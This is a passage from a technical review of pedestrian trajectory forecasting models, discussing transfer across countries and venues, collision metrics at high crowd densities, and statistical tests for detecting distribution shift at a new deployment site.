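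For accepted gaps, models trained in the other country did almost as well as models trained locally. Their error was only about 0.01 seconds larger in each direction, compared with an average error of more than a second. Zhang and colleagues point out that the German neural network had a smaller error in Japan than in Germany, because the Japanese choices were easier to predict. A network trained in Japan still did slightly better there.

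The figures in the "trained there" columns may also be slightly too good, because the researchers divided the data by trial, so the same person could be in both the training and test data. When they divided it by participant, the neural network trained in Japan predicted German gaps slightly better than the one trained in Germany, with an error of 1.10 seconds compared with 1.13. Differences of a few hundredths of a second are therefore probably due to chance.

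Moving a model to another country affected its path predictions more, especially from Germany to Japan. Before entry, the ADE of the neural network trained in Germany was 0.28 m higher than that of a network trained in Japan. Nearly all of this difference came from people who crossed directly, for whom the error doubled from 0.68 to 1.38 m, while the error for people who used the zebra crossing hardly changed. The network trained in Germany seems to have been poor at predicting which route a person would choose. With the extra information available at the moment of entry, the transferred random forest's error was only 3 to 4 cm higher than that of a locally trained one. A model that also used the person's past positions might do better still, because people often turn towards a zebra crossing before they reach the kerb.

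Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to train a single model for both countries. One was clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases without using country labels. For paths, a classifier then predicts a new person's group before the model makes its forecast. The table gives averages over the two countries for people not in the training data. The figures for gaps and zebra use come from neural networks, and those for paths come from random forests using the information available before entry.

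| Training method | Accepted gap, mean error (s) | Zebra use, accuracy | Path, ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each country | 1.08 | 94.1% | 0.79 |
| One model for both | 1.06 | 95.2% | 0.73 |
| One model, with the country as an input | 1.08 | 94.1% | 0.73 |
| One model, with clusters | 1.06 | 94.8% | 0.65 |

Adding the country as an input to these models didn't improve on combining the data. Clustering made little difference to predictions of gaps and did slightly worse than combining for zebra use, but it clearly improved predictions of paths. Grouping people by whether they used the zebra crossing reduced the path error further, to 0.63 m. Knowing what a person was about to do helped more than knowing which country they were in. Part of the combined model's improvement over separate models may come from having about twice as much data to learn from.

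The study used a virtual street, where nobody can get hurt, and one city to represent each country. The direction of traffic could also have affected the results. In an example in the paper, the car in the near lane comes from the left, as it would in Germany but not in Japan. If the Japanese participants saw the same layout, they had to look for cars on the unfamiliar side, which alone could have made them wait longer.

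### Indian traffic seen from a car

Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, tested existing models on a new dataset of Indian traffic. IDD-PeD has more than 5,000 pedestrians, filmed from moving cars by day and night, often in places without signals or marked crossings. The researchers compared the results with those on JAAD and PIE, two older datasets also filmed from cars but in more orderly traffic.

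Eight models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later all did worse on IDD-PeD than on either of two older datasets, JAAD and PIE. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher rating to a random person who crosses than to a random person who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. PCPA did best on IDD-PeD, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.79 on JAAD and 0.86 on PIE. MaskPCPA, which matched or beat PCPA on the older datasets, scored 0.61 on IDD-PeD.

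Path errors were also higher on IDD-PeD. For SGNet, the best of the four path models, the best-of-20 squared error over 1.5 seconds was 88 squared pixels on PIE, 197 on JAAD and 310 on IDD-PeD. Bokkasam and colleagues conclude that existing methods aren't robust to this kind of traffic. The results show that the data are hard, but they don't measure transfer from one country to another. IDD-PeD has its own training set, with 70% of the data, so the models seem to have been trained on Indian traffic.

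Pixels are also a poor unit for comparing datasets. The same step covers more pixels when the pedestrian is near the camera, and the pedestrian's position in the image also shifts when the car carrying the camera moves. The car is stationary in many PIE frames, while its median speed in IDD-PeD is 30 km/h. SGNet's error more than doubles from PIE to JAAD, a larger relative increase than from JAAD to IDD-PeD.

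Comparisons within IDD-PeD are more informative because the country stays the same. SGNet's error was 227 squared pixels for people who didn't interact with the car and 581 for those who did. The error differed much less between places with signals or marked crossings (281) and places without them (329). PCPA's AUC fell from 0.74 by day to 0.65 at night.

The effect of interaction may reflect a real difference in behaviour. Bokkasam and colleagues describe pedestrians who hesitate, pause or turn back after starting to cross, because drivers seldom give way. A model trained where drivers usually stop would predict that these pedestrians keep crossing. This difference in behaviour would come from the drivers as much as from the pedestrians, and it could vary between streets in the same city.

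Combining datasets doesn't always help as it did in the virtual street. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) trained crossing models on PIE and JAAD together and tested each model on both datasets without retraining. These models scored substantially lower than models trained separately for each dataset. The virtual street data were meant to differ only in their participants, whereas PIE and JAAD also differ in how they were recorded.

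### Country or venue

*ACME* reports the widest test of learned models on ordinary walking, in which five models trained on ETH/UCY forecast the paths of people in other countries. The table gives their best-of-20 errors as ADE / FDE in metres. The last column includes only people who averaged more than 0.5 m/s.

| Model | ETH/UCY | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 1.50 |
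| AgentFormer | 0.23 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 1.05 |
| SGNet | 0.22 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 1.39 |
| TUTR | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 1.09 |
| MoFlow | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 1.06 |

The average ADE rose by 0.10 m for everyone and by 0.38 m for moving people. People standing still are easy to forecast, so including them hides much of the rise. If their error were zero, MoFlow's figures would imply that about 57% of the test cases were moving; any higher error would mean a smaller share. The comparison for moving people is slightly unfair because the ETH/UCY column also includes the few people who stood still in that dataset.

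These results don't show how much of the error comes from nationality. The test includes no model trained on ACME and no constant-velocity baseline, so the transfer gap is unknown. It also combines all the sites into one score. The tracks come from overhead cameras in four countries, but about 74% were recorded at a university in Singapore and a science museum in Japan.

Differences between venues can easily be mistaken for differences between countries. Visitors at the museum walked slowly and often stopped to look at exhibits, as museum visitors do anywhere. People in Bonn walked faster, but all the Bonn recordings were outdoors. *ACME* found similar speeds in open areas and corridors at the same site, and concludes that culture and the general character of the location matter more than layout. The data can't separate the effects of culture and location, because a commuter and a museum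 visitor from the same city would also walk at different speeds. In open spaces, people kept a similar distance in front of them across the sites, which is some evidence against large national differences in personal space.

One site per country is too few even if the recordings are perfect. Suppose average walking speed varies between venues within a country with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and two countries are identical overall. With k venues in each, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard deviation of:

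$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}\ \text{m/s}$$

With one venue in each country, this difference is 0.14 m/s, or 0.68 m over a 4.8-second forecast, and an evaluator could easily mistake it for a national difference. With four venues in each country, it falls to 0.07 m/s. The venues should also serve the same purpose and be recorded at similar times, for example commuter stations in the morning rush hour.

A company with a single planned site needs to know the model's error there, and doesn't have to determine whether a difference is national. The error on people using a similar venue nearby should be a better guide than the average error for the country.

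## Testing at higher crowd densities

A model that works at a venue on a quiet afternoon may fail there on a Saturday night, because people move differently in a packed crowd. They walk more slowly, by an amount that differs between countries, and have less choice about where to walk. They may also touch each other. Because they are so close together, a small forecast error can put two people in the same place.

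If people stand in a square grid at a density of ρ per square metre, neighbours' centres are 1/√ρ metres apart. If each person is a disc 0.4 m across, a density of 0.25 leaves 1.6 m of free space between neighbours. Two forecasts would each have to be wrong by 0.8 m, towards each other, before the predicted bodies touched. At a density of 3, the free space is 18 cm, and two errors of 9 cm are enough. Even the best networks have best-of-20 errors of about 20 cm on ETH/UCY.

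How hard a crowd is to predict depends on the type of flow as well as the density. In the corridor experiments in *Empirical characteristics of different types of pedestrian streams* (2012), people formed lanes both when everyone walked the same way and when two streams met. Someone in a lane mostly follows the person in front, which makes their path easier to forecast. But *Experimental and modelling studies of collision avoidance strategy choices and behavioural characteristics* found that when streams crossed, people at higher densities strayed further from the shortest path and had to avoid each other more often. An evaluator should therefore test with both the density and the type of flow expected at the site.

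### Counting predicted collisions

Average displacement error (ADE) compares each person's forecast with their own true path, so it doesn't measure where the forecasts put people relative to one another. Suppose two people walk towards each other at 1.25 m/s, and each steps 0.3 m to the right to pass. One model predicts that both carry straight on and walk through each other. Its error never exceeds 0.3 m, so its ADE is below 0.3 m. Another model predicts the sidesteps correctly but has both people walking 10% too slowly. Its error reaches 0.6 m after 4.8 seconds, and its ADE is about 0.33 m, which is a worse score than that of the model whose forecast is physically impossible.

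Korbmacher and colleagues therefore add two collision metrics. The distance-based metric is the share of test scenes in which any two predicted people come within 2R of each other at any time step, where R is the assumed body radius:

$$\mathrm{Col}=\frac{\text{scenes with } \lVert \hat{x}_i(t)-\hat{x}_j(t)\rVert\le 2R \text{ for some pair } i,j \text{ and step } t}{\text{all scenes}}$$

Their other metric uses time-to-collision, τ, the time until two people would touch if both kept their current velocity. For each of N people at each of T steps, it takes the shortest time-to-collision with any neighbour, with a maximum of 12 seconds. It then inverts the average:

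$$\mathrm{ITTC}=\frac{NT}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(\min_{j\ne i}\tau_{ij}(t),\,12\right)}$$

Lower values are better. If nobody is ever on a collision course, the result is 1/12 per second, or about 0.083. If two people already overlap, τ is zero.

The table shows both metrics, at two starting distances, for the forecast in which the two people walk straight through each other. R is 0.2 m, and the forecast has a position every 0.4 seconds.

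| Time of forecast | Distance if they start 4.5 m apart | τ (s) | Distance if they start 4.2 m apart | τ (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 3.5 m | 1.24 | 3.2 m | 1.12 |
| 0.8 s | 2.5 m | 0.84 | 2.2 m | 0.72 |
| 1.2 s | 1.5 m | 0.44 | 1.2 m | 0.32 |
| 1.6 s | 0.5 m | 0.04 | 0.2 m | 0 |
| 2.0 to 4.8 s | 0.5 m, then growing | 12 | 0.8 m, then growing | 12 |

The distance-based metric counts a collision only for the 4.2 m start. With the 4.5 m start, the walkers are 0.5 m apart at the time steps just before and just after they meet, so they are not touching at any time step. The time-to-collision metric gives 0.122 per second in both cases. The difference matters less in dense crowds, where people move only a short distance between steps.

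The distance-based metric also treats brushing shoulders the same as a head-on crash and counts friends who walk very close together as colliding. Korbmacher and colleagues found such "collisions" in the real ETH/UCY tracks. The time-to-collision metric can also count friends as colliding, because those who overlap get a τ of zero.

Crowded scenes also contain many more pairs of people who might collide. Fifteen people form 105 pairs, while 60 people form 1,770. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly colliding in a model's predictions, about 10% of the smaller scenes would contain a collision, compared with 83% of the larger ones. A higher collision rate at higher density therefore doesn't prove that the model is worse at predicting how two people avoid each other. Evaluators should also compute the collision rate for the true tracks and compare the two rates at each density.

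### Five methods in a laboratory corridor

Korbmacher and colleagues tested five methods on ETH/UCY and on data from experiments at the Jülich research centre. In the experiments, two streams of people walked in opposite directions along a corridor 4 m wide, and cameras recorded a 10 m stretch. The six runs provided 3,096 tracks and had average densities of 0.38, 0.58, 1.00, 2.32, 2.64 and 3.0 people per square metre. The highest density at any moment was almost 3.8.

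The researchers compared the constant-velocity baseline, the social force model, ORCA, a plain LSTM that ignores neighbours, and Social LSTM. They fitted the parameters of the social force model and ORCA to the training tracks, so these hand-written rules could also adapt to the corridor. The table shows the trends for 4.8-second forecasts, with collisions counted by the distance-based metric.

| Method | ADE in the corridor as density rises | Predicted collisions at high density |
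|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Falls | Most of the five |
| Social force | Falls | Closest to the rate in the true tracks |
| ORCA | Rises, and is very high above 2 people per m² | None |
| Plain LSTM | Lowest of the five, and lower still at 2 to 3 people per m² | Fewer than Social LSTM |
| Social LSTM | Rises, but stays below the hand-written rules | More than the plain LSTM |

Both networks had a lower ADE than the other three methods at every corridor density, but they predicted many more collisions than the social force model or ORCA. They predicted fewer collisions than constant velocity on the distance-based metric, but Social LSTM was sometimes worse than constant velocity on the time-to-collision metric.

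A collision count isn't enough on its own to evaluate a forecast. ORCA, for example, forbids velocities that lead to collisions, which can leave a walker in a packed corridor with no way forward. Its predicted walkers then freeze when real ones would keep moving. The forecast contains no collisions, but it is useless to a planner who needs to know how quickly the corridor will empty.

Social LSTM did slightly better than the plain LSTM on ETH/UCY but worse in the corridor, even though it also used the motion of neighbouring pedestrians. A likely reason is that when people walk in lanes, a person's own recent speed already reflects the people ahead of them, so pooling the motion of many neighbours adds little.

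The collision rates depend heavily on the assumed body size. With a radius of 0.1 m, there were almost no collisions in the true high-density tracks, but with 0.2 m there were many. People in a tight crowd turn their shoulders and stand closer together than two circles of that size would allow. So some of the collisions counted in a forecast with a 0.2 m radius are normal crowding.

To reduce predicted collisions, the researchers added a penalty for short times-to-collision to Social LSTM's training. This halved collisions on the low-density data without increasing ADE. On the high-density data, it reduced them by 20% and slightly lowered ADE. At least some of the impossible forecasts therefore came from training the network only on distance.

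None of these results measures transfer to a higher density. The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, all from the same recordings, so the networks had already learned from dense corridors when they were tested on them. The results don't show that a model trained on ETH/UCY would have a low ADE at three people per square metre.

### Lyon's Festival of Lights

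Korbmacher and Tordeux (2024), in *Toward Better Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions*, used a real crowd rather than people in a laboratory corridor, who follow instructions and have no destination of their own. They filmed part of a square in Lyon during the 2022 Festival of Lights and extracted 5,195 tracks, with an average speed of 0.62 m/s. During each light show, most visitors stood elsewhere in the square, and people walked through the filmed area in both directions. When the show ended, the crowd left for the next event, mostly in one direction, often with more than 120 people in an area of 58.5 square metres. Densities ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre.

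The researchers divided the scenes into four density classes, partly because two clustering algorithms put boundaries at similar densities. The networks took three seconds of motion as input and predicted the next four. "Sorted" in the table means the researchers trained a separate network for each class and chose one according to the scene's density. Each cell gives ADE / FDE in metres for a single forecast, then the percentage of scenes with a predicted collision at a radius of 0.2 m.

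| Method | Below 0.7 people per m² | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.71 / 0.97, 55% | 0.85 / 0.98, 46% | 0.53 / 0.80, 62% | 0.44 / 0.67, 82% |
| Social force | 0.78 / 1.33, 24% | 0.55 / 0.89, 31% | 0.50 / 0.82, 36% | 0.36 / 0.63, 55% |
| Plain LSTM | 0.50 / 0.99, 32% | 0.33 / 0.63, 38% | 0.29 / 0.52, 36% | 0.24 / 0.41, 64% |
| Social LSTM | 0.53 / 1.02, 58% | 0.37 / 0.73, 59% | 0.41 / 0.78, 64% | 0.35 / 0.66, 75% |
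| Social GAN | 0.53 / 0.99, 31% | 0.39 / 0.72, 32% | 0.36 / 0.61, 32% | 0.25 / 0.41, 56% |
| Sorted Social LSTM | 0.48 / 0.93, 31% | 0.30 / 0.63, 36% | 0.26 / 0.40, 42% | 0.24 / 0.41, 52% |
| Sorted Social GAN | 0.44 / 0.83, 33% | 0.27 / 0.52, 40% | 0.28 / 0.50, 35% | 0.26 / 0.43, 59% |
| Sorted Social LSTM with collision penalty | 0.39 / 0.73, 29% | 0.30 / 0.62, 23% | 0.23 / 0.36, 36% | 0.24 / 0.41, 52% |

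The plain LSTM's average displacement error (ADE) was less than half as large in the densest class as in the sparsest. Korbmacher and Tordeux explain that people in dense crowds walk more slowly and so cover less ground during the forecast. If people walked at 1.0 m/s in the sparsest class and 0.4 m/s in the densest, they would cover 4 m and 1.6 m in four seconds, and the LSTM's final error would be about a quarter of the distance in both cases. Comparing errors only in metres can therefore make a model seem most accurate in the densest crowds, which are also the most dangerous.

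The ADE figures for constant velocity may be unreliable. Its error should start near zero and grow, so the average should be roughly half the final error, as it is for most of the networks. In the two sparsest classes, the average is 73% and 87% of the final error, which suggests a mistake or a difference in the calculation. FDE may be the safer comparison. None of the three unsorted networks had a lower FDE than constant velocity in the sparsest class, but the plain LSTM's FDE was 35 to 39% lower in the other three.

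This advantage is larger than the Jülich results suggest. In *Evaluation of the use of deep learning algorithms*, a thesis that includes both studies, Korbmacher (2024) calls the networks' advantage in distance error over physics-based models marginal at high density. The dense flow at Lyon was mostly one-way, which may have suited the LSTM. Slow walkers also sway from side to side, so their latest step can be a poor guide to where they are going. The smoother version of the baseline might reduce the LSTM's lead.

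Sorting by density lowered Social LSTM's ADE by 9 to 37% in every class and greatly reduced its collisions. But the unsorted Social LSTM was a weak starting point, and sorting brought its ADE only 0 to 3 cm below that of the unsorted plain LSTM. Sorting also lowered Social GAN's ADE in three of the four classes, but raised its collision rate in all four.

The effect of the collision penalty depended on density. In the sparsest class, the best weight for the penalty reduced ADE by 19% and collisions by 6%. In the next class, it reduced ADE by 3% and collisions by 40%. Above 1.6 people per square metre, a penalty could reduce collisions by 37%, but only by increasing ADE. Korbmacher and Tordeux suggest that people in sparse crowds steer around each other, whereas people in dense crowds have to follow whoever is ahead, so time-to-collision explains less of what they do.

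### A body size that depends on the crowd

The assumption of a fixed body size could also explain why the penalty worked less well in dense crowds. If the training treats everyone as a disc with a radius of 0.2 m, it penalises the network for predicting distances between people that are normal in a tight crowd. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* proposes a dynamic occupied space loss, which adjusts the radius to each scene.

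To estimate the radius, the method finds all pairs of people whose recorded positions are less than 0.4 m apart and takes half their average distance. It calculates this at each step and then averages over the forecast period. Let R̄ be the result. If the network predicts two people at a distance d of less than 2R̄, the training adds a penalty that grows as they get closer:

$$\text{loss}=\mathrm{ADE}+\lambda\sum_{d<2\bar{R}}\left(1-\frac{d}{2\bar{R}}\right)$$

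The weight λ sets how much collisions matter compared with distance error. Suppose two pairs in the recording are 0.30 and 0.36 m apart. The estimated radius R̄ is then 0.165 m, so the penalty applies below 0.33 m. A predicted distance of 0.35 m adds no penalty, although it would with a fixed radius of 0.2 m. A predicted distance of 0.25 m adds a penalty of 0.24. Since only pairs less than 0.4 m apart are used in the estimate, the radius is always below 0.2 m. In a sparse scene, it mostly reflects how close friends walk to each other.

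The researchers tested the loss on the Lyon data, using the same four density ranges. Their collision rate is the average share of people in each scene who collide, so it isn't comparable with the earlier rate, which was the share of scenes with a collision. For a single scene in which two of three people collide, the new rate is 67% and the earlier one is 100%.

| Training of Social LSTM | Below 0.7 people per m² | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |
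|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per class, distance only | 40.6% | 29.2% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| One network per class, new loss | 22.9% | 12.3% | 25.5% | 47.4% |
| One network for all, distance only | 41.6% | 29.0% | 36.9% | 57.4% |
| One network for all, new loss | 35.4% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 45.8% |

The new loss reduced collisions in every class, and ADE fell by up to 4 cm. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in collisions as up to 31%, but 31% is roughly the average. With separate networks, the reduction was 58% in the second-sparsest class and only 8% in the densest. Even with the new loss, almost half the people in the densest scenes had a predicted collision.

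Part of that remaining collision rate may come from the scoring, which still uses a fixed radius of 0.2 m, so even a network that reproduced the crowd's true spacing would be scored as having collisions. The older time-to-collision penalty reduced the densest class's rate further, to 38.7% with separate networks, but increased ADE from 0.26 to 0.32 m. A planner would need the collision rate in the true tracks to know which of these forecasts is more realistic.

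The results also cast doubt on whether sorting by density helps. The table compares the ADE of Social LSTM, trained without a collision penalty, in the two Lyon studies.

| Study and training | Below 0.7 people per m² | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, one network for all (m) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2024, one network per class (m) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
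| 2025, one network for all (m) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2025, one network per class (m) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Sorting by density helped in every class in the 2024 study and made ADE worse in every class in the 2025 study. A shortage of training data is a likely reason for the 2025 result, since the network for the sparsest class had only 440 training tracks, while the combined network had 5,773. Sorting may have helped in 2024 simply because the combined network was poorly trained. Its error in the third class was almost twice that of its 2025 counterpart. The studies also divided the data and measured the area of a scene differently, so small differences between their results mean little. A separate model for busy periods won't necessarily do better than one trained on everything.

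### Training on sparse crowds and testing on dense ones

Very few experiments train a forecasting model on sparse crowds and test it on dense ones. Both Lyon studies had a network and a set of test tracks for each of the four density classes, but they report each network's results only for the class it was trained on. Running every network on the other three classes would have given 12 transfer results, including one from the sparsest class to the densest.

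*Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (2023) takes models trained on the ETH/UCY and Stanford recordings, runs them in denser simulated crowds, and counts collisions. Because a simulation has no true paths to compare with the forecasts, this test can reveal impossible forecasts but not plausible ones that differ from what real people would do.

The paper's own model is a social force model in which neural networks set the strength of each force. Its built-in repulsion, which an ordinary neural network lacks, provides some basis for predicting motion when neighbours are closer than any in the training data, although the learned strength may still be wrong.

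The model also transferred well between places. It had a best-of-20 ADE of 6.55 pixels on Stanford when trained on ETH/UCY, and 6.46 when trained on Stanford. Y-net, a network without explicit forces, had errors of 30.59 and 7.85 pixels respectively. The force model takes its end points from a separate, pre-trained network, so the comparison is fair only if that network wasn't trained on Stanford either. The result is also little evidence about density, because Korbmacher and Tordeux list Stanford among the datasets that stay below 0.2 people per square metre.

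Descriptions of a crowd as dense can be misleading. *Scenario Generalization of Data-driven Imitation Models in Crowd Simulation* (2019) compares simulation models on increasingly dense simulated crowds, then applies them to recordings from a railway station. It calls the station's density quite high, with about 500 people in four minutes. But the station measures 25 m by 100 m, so even if all 500 were there at once, the density would be only 0.2 people per square metre.

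*Learning Extremely High Density Crowds as Active Matters* (2025) forecasts the velocity of packed crowds instead of individual paths. The researchers trained their model on a drill in which people were told to be peaceful, then tested it on drills in the same place with neutral and aggressive behaviour. It was less accurate on both. Some of the drop may be because aggressive crowds are harder to predict, since a comparison method's error was also nearly three times as high for the aggressive drill as for the peaceful one. The test suggests that even a model trained on dense crowds can become less accurate when a crowd's behaviour changes.

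An evaluator could use the Lyon data to measure the transfer gap for density directly. They would train one network on 440 tracks from the sparsest class and another on 440 from the densest, then test both on different people from the densest class. They would also need to match the direction of flow, because the sparse periods at Lyon were mostly two-way and the dense ones mostly one-way. Otherwise, the network trained on sparse crowds could fail because it has seen few one-way crowds, and the result would look like an effect of density.

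## Detecting a mismatch from a short recording at the new site

Pedestrian forecasts can be checked within seconds, sooner than many other kinds of prediction. An evaluator who films and tracks people at the new site can compare each 4.8-second forecast with the path the person actually took. The only manual work is checking the tracks. A pilot recording of a few hours can therefore show how people at the site move and how far the model's forecasts miss.

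*Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone* (Safaei, 2026) describes a system that forecasts each person's position as a probability map. No handheld-phone videos came with true pedestrian positions, so Safaei scored each map against the position that the system's own tracker measured later. This comparison can't reveal an error that affects the forecast and the later measurement equally. For example, if the assumed camera height is wrong, every distance is wrong by the same factor in both.

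The scores also leave out people the tracker loses before the forecast ends. Safaei could score 1,870 forecasts for 337 people 1.2 seconds ahead, but only 566 for 70 people 4.8 seconds ahead. People who turn sharply or disappear into a crowd are probably easier to lose, so the average error for those who remain may be too low. In one clip the tracker also followed shop-window mannequins, which the constant-velocity baseline predicts almost perfectly. An evaluator should check a sample of tracks against the video and report how many people the tracker lost before the end of the forecast.

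### Choosing hours, days and events

The recordings should cover the conditions in which the model will be used. For the robot in the railway concourse, that means the morning rush, the middle of the day, the late evening and the weekend. The evaluator has to plan recordings of rare events. If football crowds fill the concourse for 2% of its opening hours, twelve sessions at random times have a 78% chance of missing them entirely.

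Many short sessions on different days are better than one long one, because everyone in a session shares its weather, train delays and crowd. Suppose the average error varies between sessions with a standard deviation s_b, and individual errors vary within a session with a standard deviation s_w. With k sessions and n independent people in total, the standard error of the overall average is:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{k}+\frac{s_w^2}{n}}$$

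If s_b is 10 cm and s_w is 40 cm, recording 1,200 people in a single four-hour session gives a standard error of 10 cm, and filming for longer that afternoon would barely reduce it. Recording the same number of people over twelve 20-minute sessions would reduce it to 3 cm.

The evaluator should report each condition separately and, in any overall average, weight it by its share of operating time. Otherwise the rush hour will dominate the average because it has the most people.

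### People who walk together

When five friends stop to look at a departure board, one decision produces five large errors. Counting those errors separately, like counting overlapping windows from one person separately, makes a result look more certain than it is. If errors within groups of m people have a correlation of ρ, n people provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. For example, 200 people in groups of five are equivalent to about 77 independent people if ρ is 0.4, and to 40 if everyone in a group has the same error. Strangers can also share errors, for instance when they leave the same train or wait at the same red light, which is another reason to resample in blocks of several minutes.

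In Safaei's results, the uncertainty depends heavily on whether people or whole clips are resampled. On seven new clips, the system's average score at 1.2 seconds ahead was better than constant velocity's by 0.17 on a logarithmic scale. Resampling people gave a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.27 for this advantage, but resampling whole clips gave −0.14 to 0.51, so the system could easily be no better than constant velocity in places like these.

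### A two-sample test on how people move

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would produce. The evaluator can use it to compare the motion features profiled at the two sites, such as mean speed, path efficiency and local density. To do this, the evaluator represents each piece of track as a short list of these features, each divided by its standard deviation in the source data so that none dominates because of its units.

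Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two collections of such lists are. It starts from a similarity between any two pieces, a and b, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width σ sets how quickly the similarity falls, and a common choice is the median distance between pieces. With x for pieces from the source and z for pieces from the target, the squared discrepancy is:

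$$D^2=\text{mean }k(x,x')+\text{mean }k(z,z')-2\,\text{mean }k(x,z)$$

The first two averages are over pairs of different pieces from the same site, and the last is over pairs with one piece from each site. If the sites are alike, pieces are as similar across sites as within them, so D² is close to zero.

Suppose three people at the source site walk at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 m/s, and three at the target site walk at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m/s. For simplicity, this example uses the raw speeds and sets σ to 0.5 m/s. The average similarity is 0.96 within each site and 0.61 between them, so D² is about 0.71.

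A permutation test shows whether a D² of 0.71 would be surprising if the sites were alike. In that case the labels "source" and "target" would be arbitrary, so the evaluator recalculates D² for each of the 20 ways to label three of the six people "source" and the other three "target". Only the real labelling and the one that swaps the two sites give a value as high as 0.71, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three people per site, the p-value can never be lower than that, however different their speeds are.

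With larger samples there are too many divisions to try them all, so the evaluator shuffles the labels at random, say 999 times. If c of the shuffles give a D² at least as high as the original labels do, the p-value is (1 + c)/1,000. The evaluator should shuffle whole groups or sessions, not single pieces of track. If all the source data come from one afternoon, shuffling cannot separate a difference between the sites from a difference between days.

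A low p-value shows that a difference exists but not that it is large. With tens of thousands of independent pieces, the test could detect a difference in walking speed of a few centimetres per second, which would hardly affect the forecasts. The value of D between different sessions at the source, such as a Monday and a Saturday, is a useful baseline. If D between the source and the new site is no larger than that, the difference is probably harmless.

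The test can't detect a change in how people respond to the same inputs, such as stepping left instead of right. Since the pilot also records where people went next, the evaluator could add the future path to each list, keeping left and right distinct. The test could then detect the change, but a low p-value could result from a change in either the situations or the responses.

### A novelty score from inside the model

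Motion features chosen by hand may leave out something that the network relies on. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, instead measured how unusual a scene looks in the network's own internal features. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the forecasting network as usual, then freeze it. Its first part, the encoder, turns each road user's track and surroundings into a list of 128 numbers, h.
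2. Run the training data through the encoder and collect the lists.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to them. This describes the training data as several overlapping clouds, each with a centre μ, a spread Σ and a share φ of the data. Wiederer and colleagues used six clouds.
4. For a new scene, calculate how thinly the clouds cover its position:

$$\text{novelty}(h)=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{6}\phi_c\,\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

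A high score means that few training scenes had similar features. An evaluator could set a threshold at the score that 5% of new people in the source data exceed, then calculate the percentage of people in the pilot recording who exceed it. A result of 20% would suggest that the network often receives unfamiliar inputs at the new site.

The published results are weak. Wiederer and colleagues tested the score on Shifts, a self-driving dataset. The training data came from Moscow in dry weather, and about 27% of the 36,804 test sequences were shifted, meaning they came from other cities or from rain or snow. The score had an AUC of 56.8%, which is the chance that it ranked a shifted sequence above a familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the other methods tested reached at most 54.6%. Wiederer and colleagues also chose the number of clouds using examples labelled as shifted, which an evaluator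 may not have.

Part of the reason may be that most driving in a new city is still ordinary driving. The network's average error rose only 20%, from 1.03 m in familiar conditions to 1.23 m in the shifted ones.

A score that can barely classify single scenes may still detect a shift across a whole pilot. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 56.8% means that the averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 200 independent people, that difference is 3.4 standard errors, which would be hard to miss. If the 200 provide only as much information as 40 independent people, it is 1.5 standard errors and could be chance.

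Novelty is also a poor guide to which forecasts will be wrong. Wiederer and colleagues ranked scenes by different scores, removed the highest-ranked ones step by step and averaged the error of those that remained. The average was 0.44 with the novelty score and 0.23 with a small network trained to predict the size of the error. A random order gave 0.54 and a perfect one 0.19. One person crossing an empty square can be easy to forecast even if the scene is unfamiliar, and familiarity may not help at a junction where people go either way.

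In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) raised the figure on Shifts from 56.8% to 71.0%. They freeze the encoder and train a second decoder to forecast the later half of the observed track from the earlier half. Since the later half is already known, they can calculate the loss immediately. Their score is the size of that loss's gradient at the decoder's last layer, which measures how strongly the loss would push the network's internal values to change. The loss itself was almost useless as a score, at 51%.

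De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data in Argoverse, another driving dataset, and then tried to detect them. The detection scores were 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, so a rule that flags large gradients would often flag the wrong scenes. They attribute this to unstable training. Before relying on a gradient score, an evaluator should check whether it rises or falls on something known to be unfamiliar, such as cyclists for a model trained only on pedestrians.

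These tests all used driving data, so it is still unknown how well the scores work on pedestrian crowds. The two scores, like the motion test, cannot detect a change in what people do next.

### Coverage of an error radius

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a radius around each forecast that should contain the pedestrian's true position at a chosen rate. Checking how often the radius contains the true position at the new site is the most direct of these tests, because it compares forecasts with where people actually walked.

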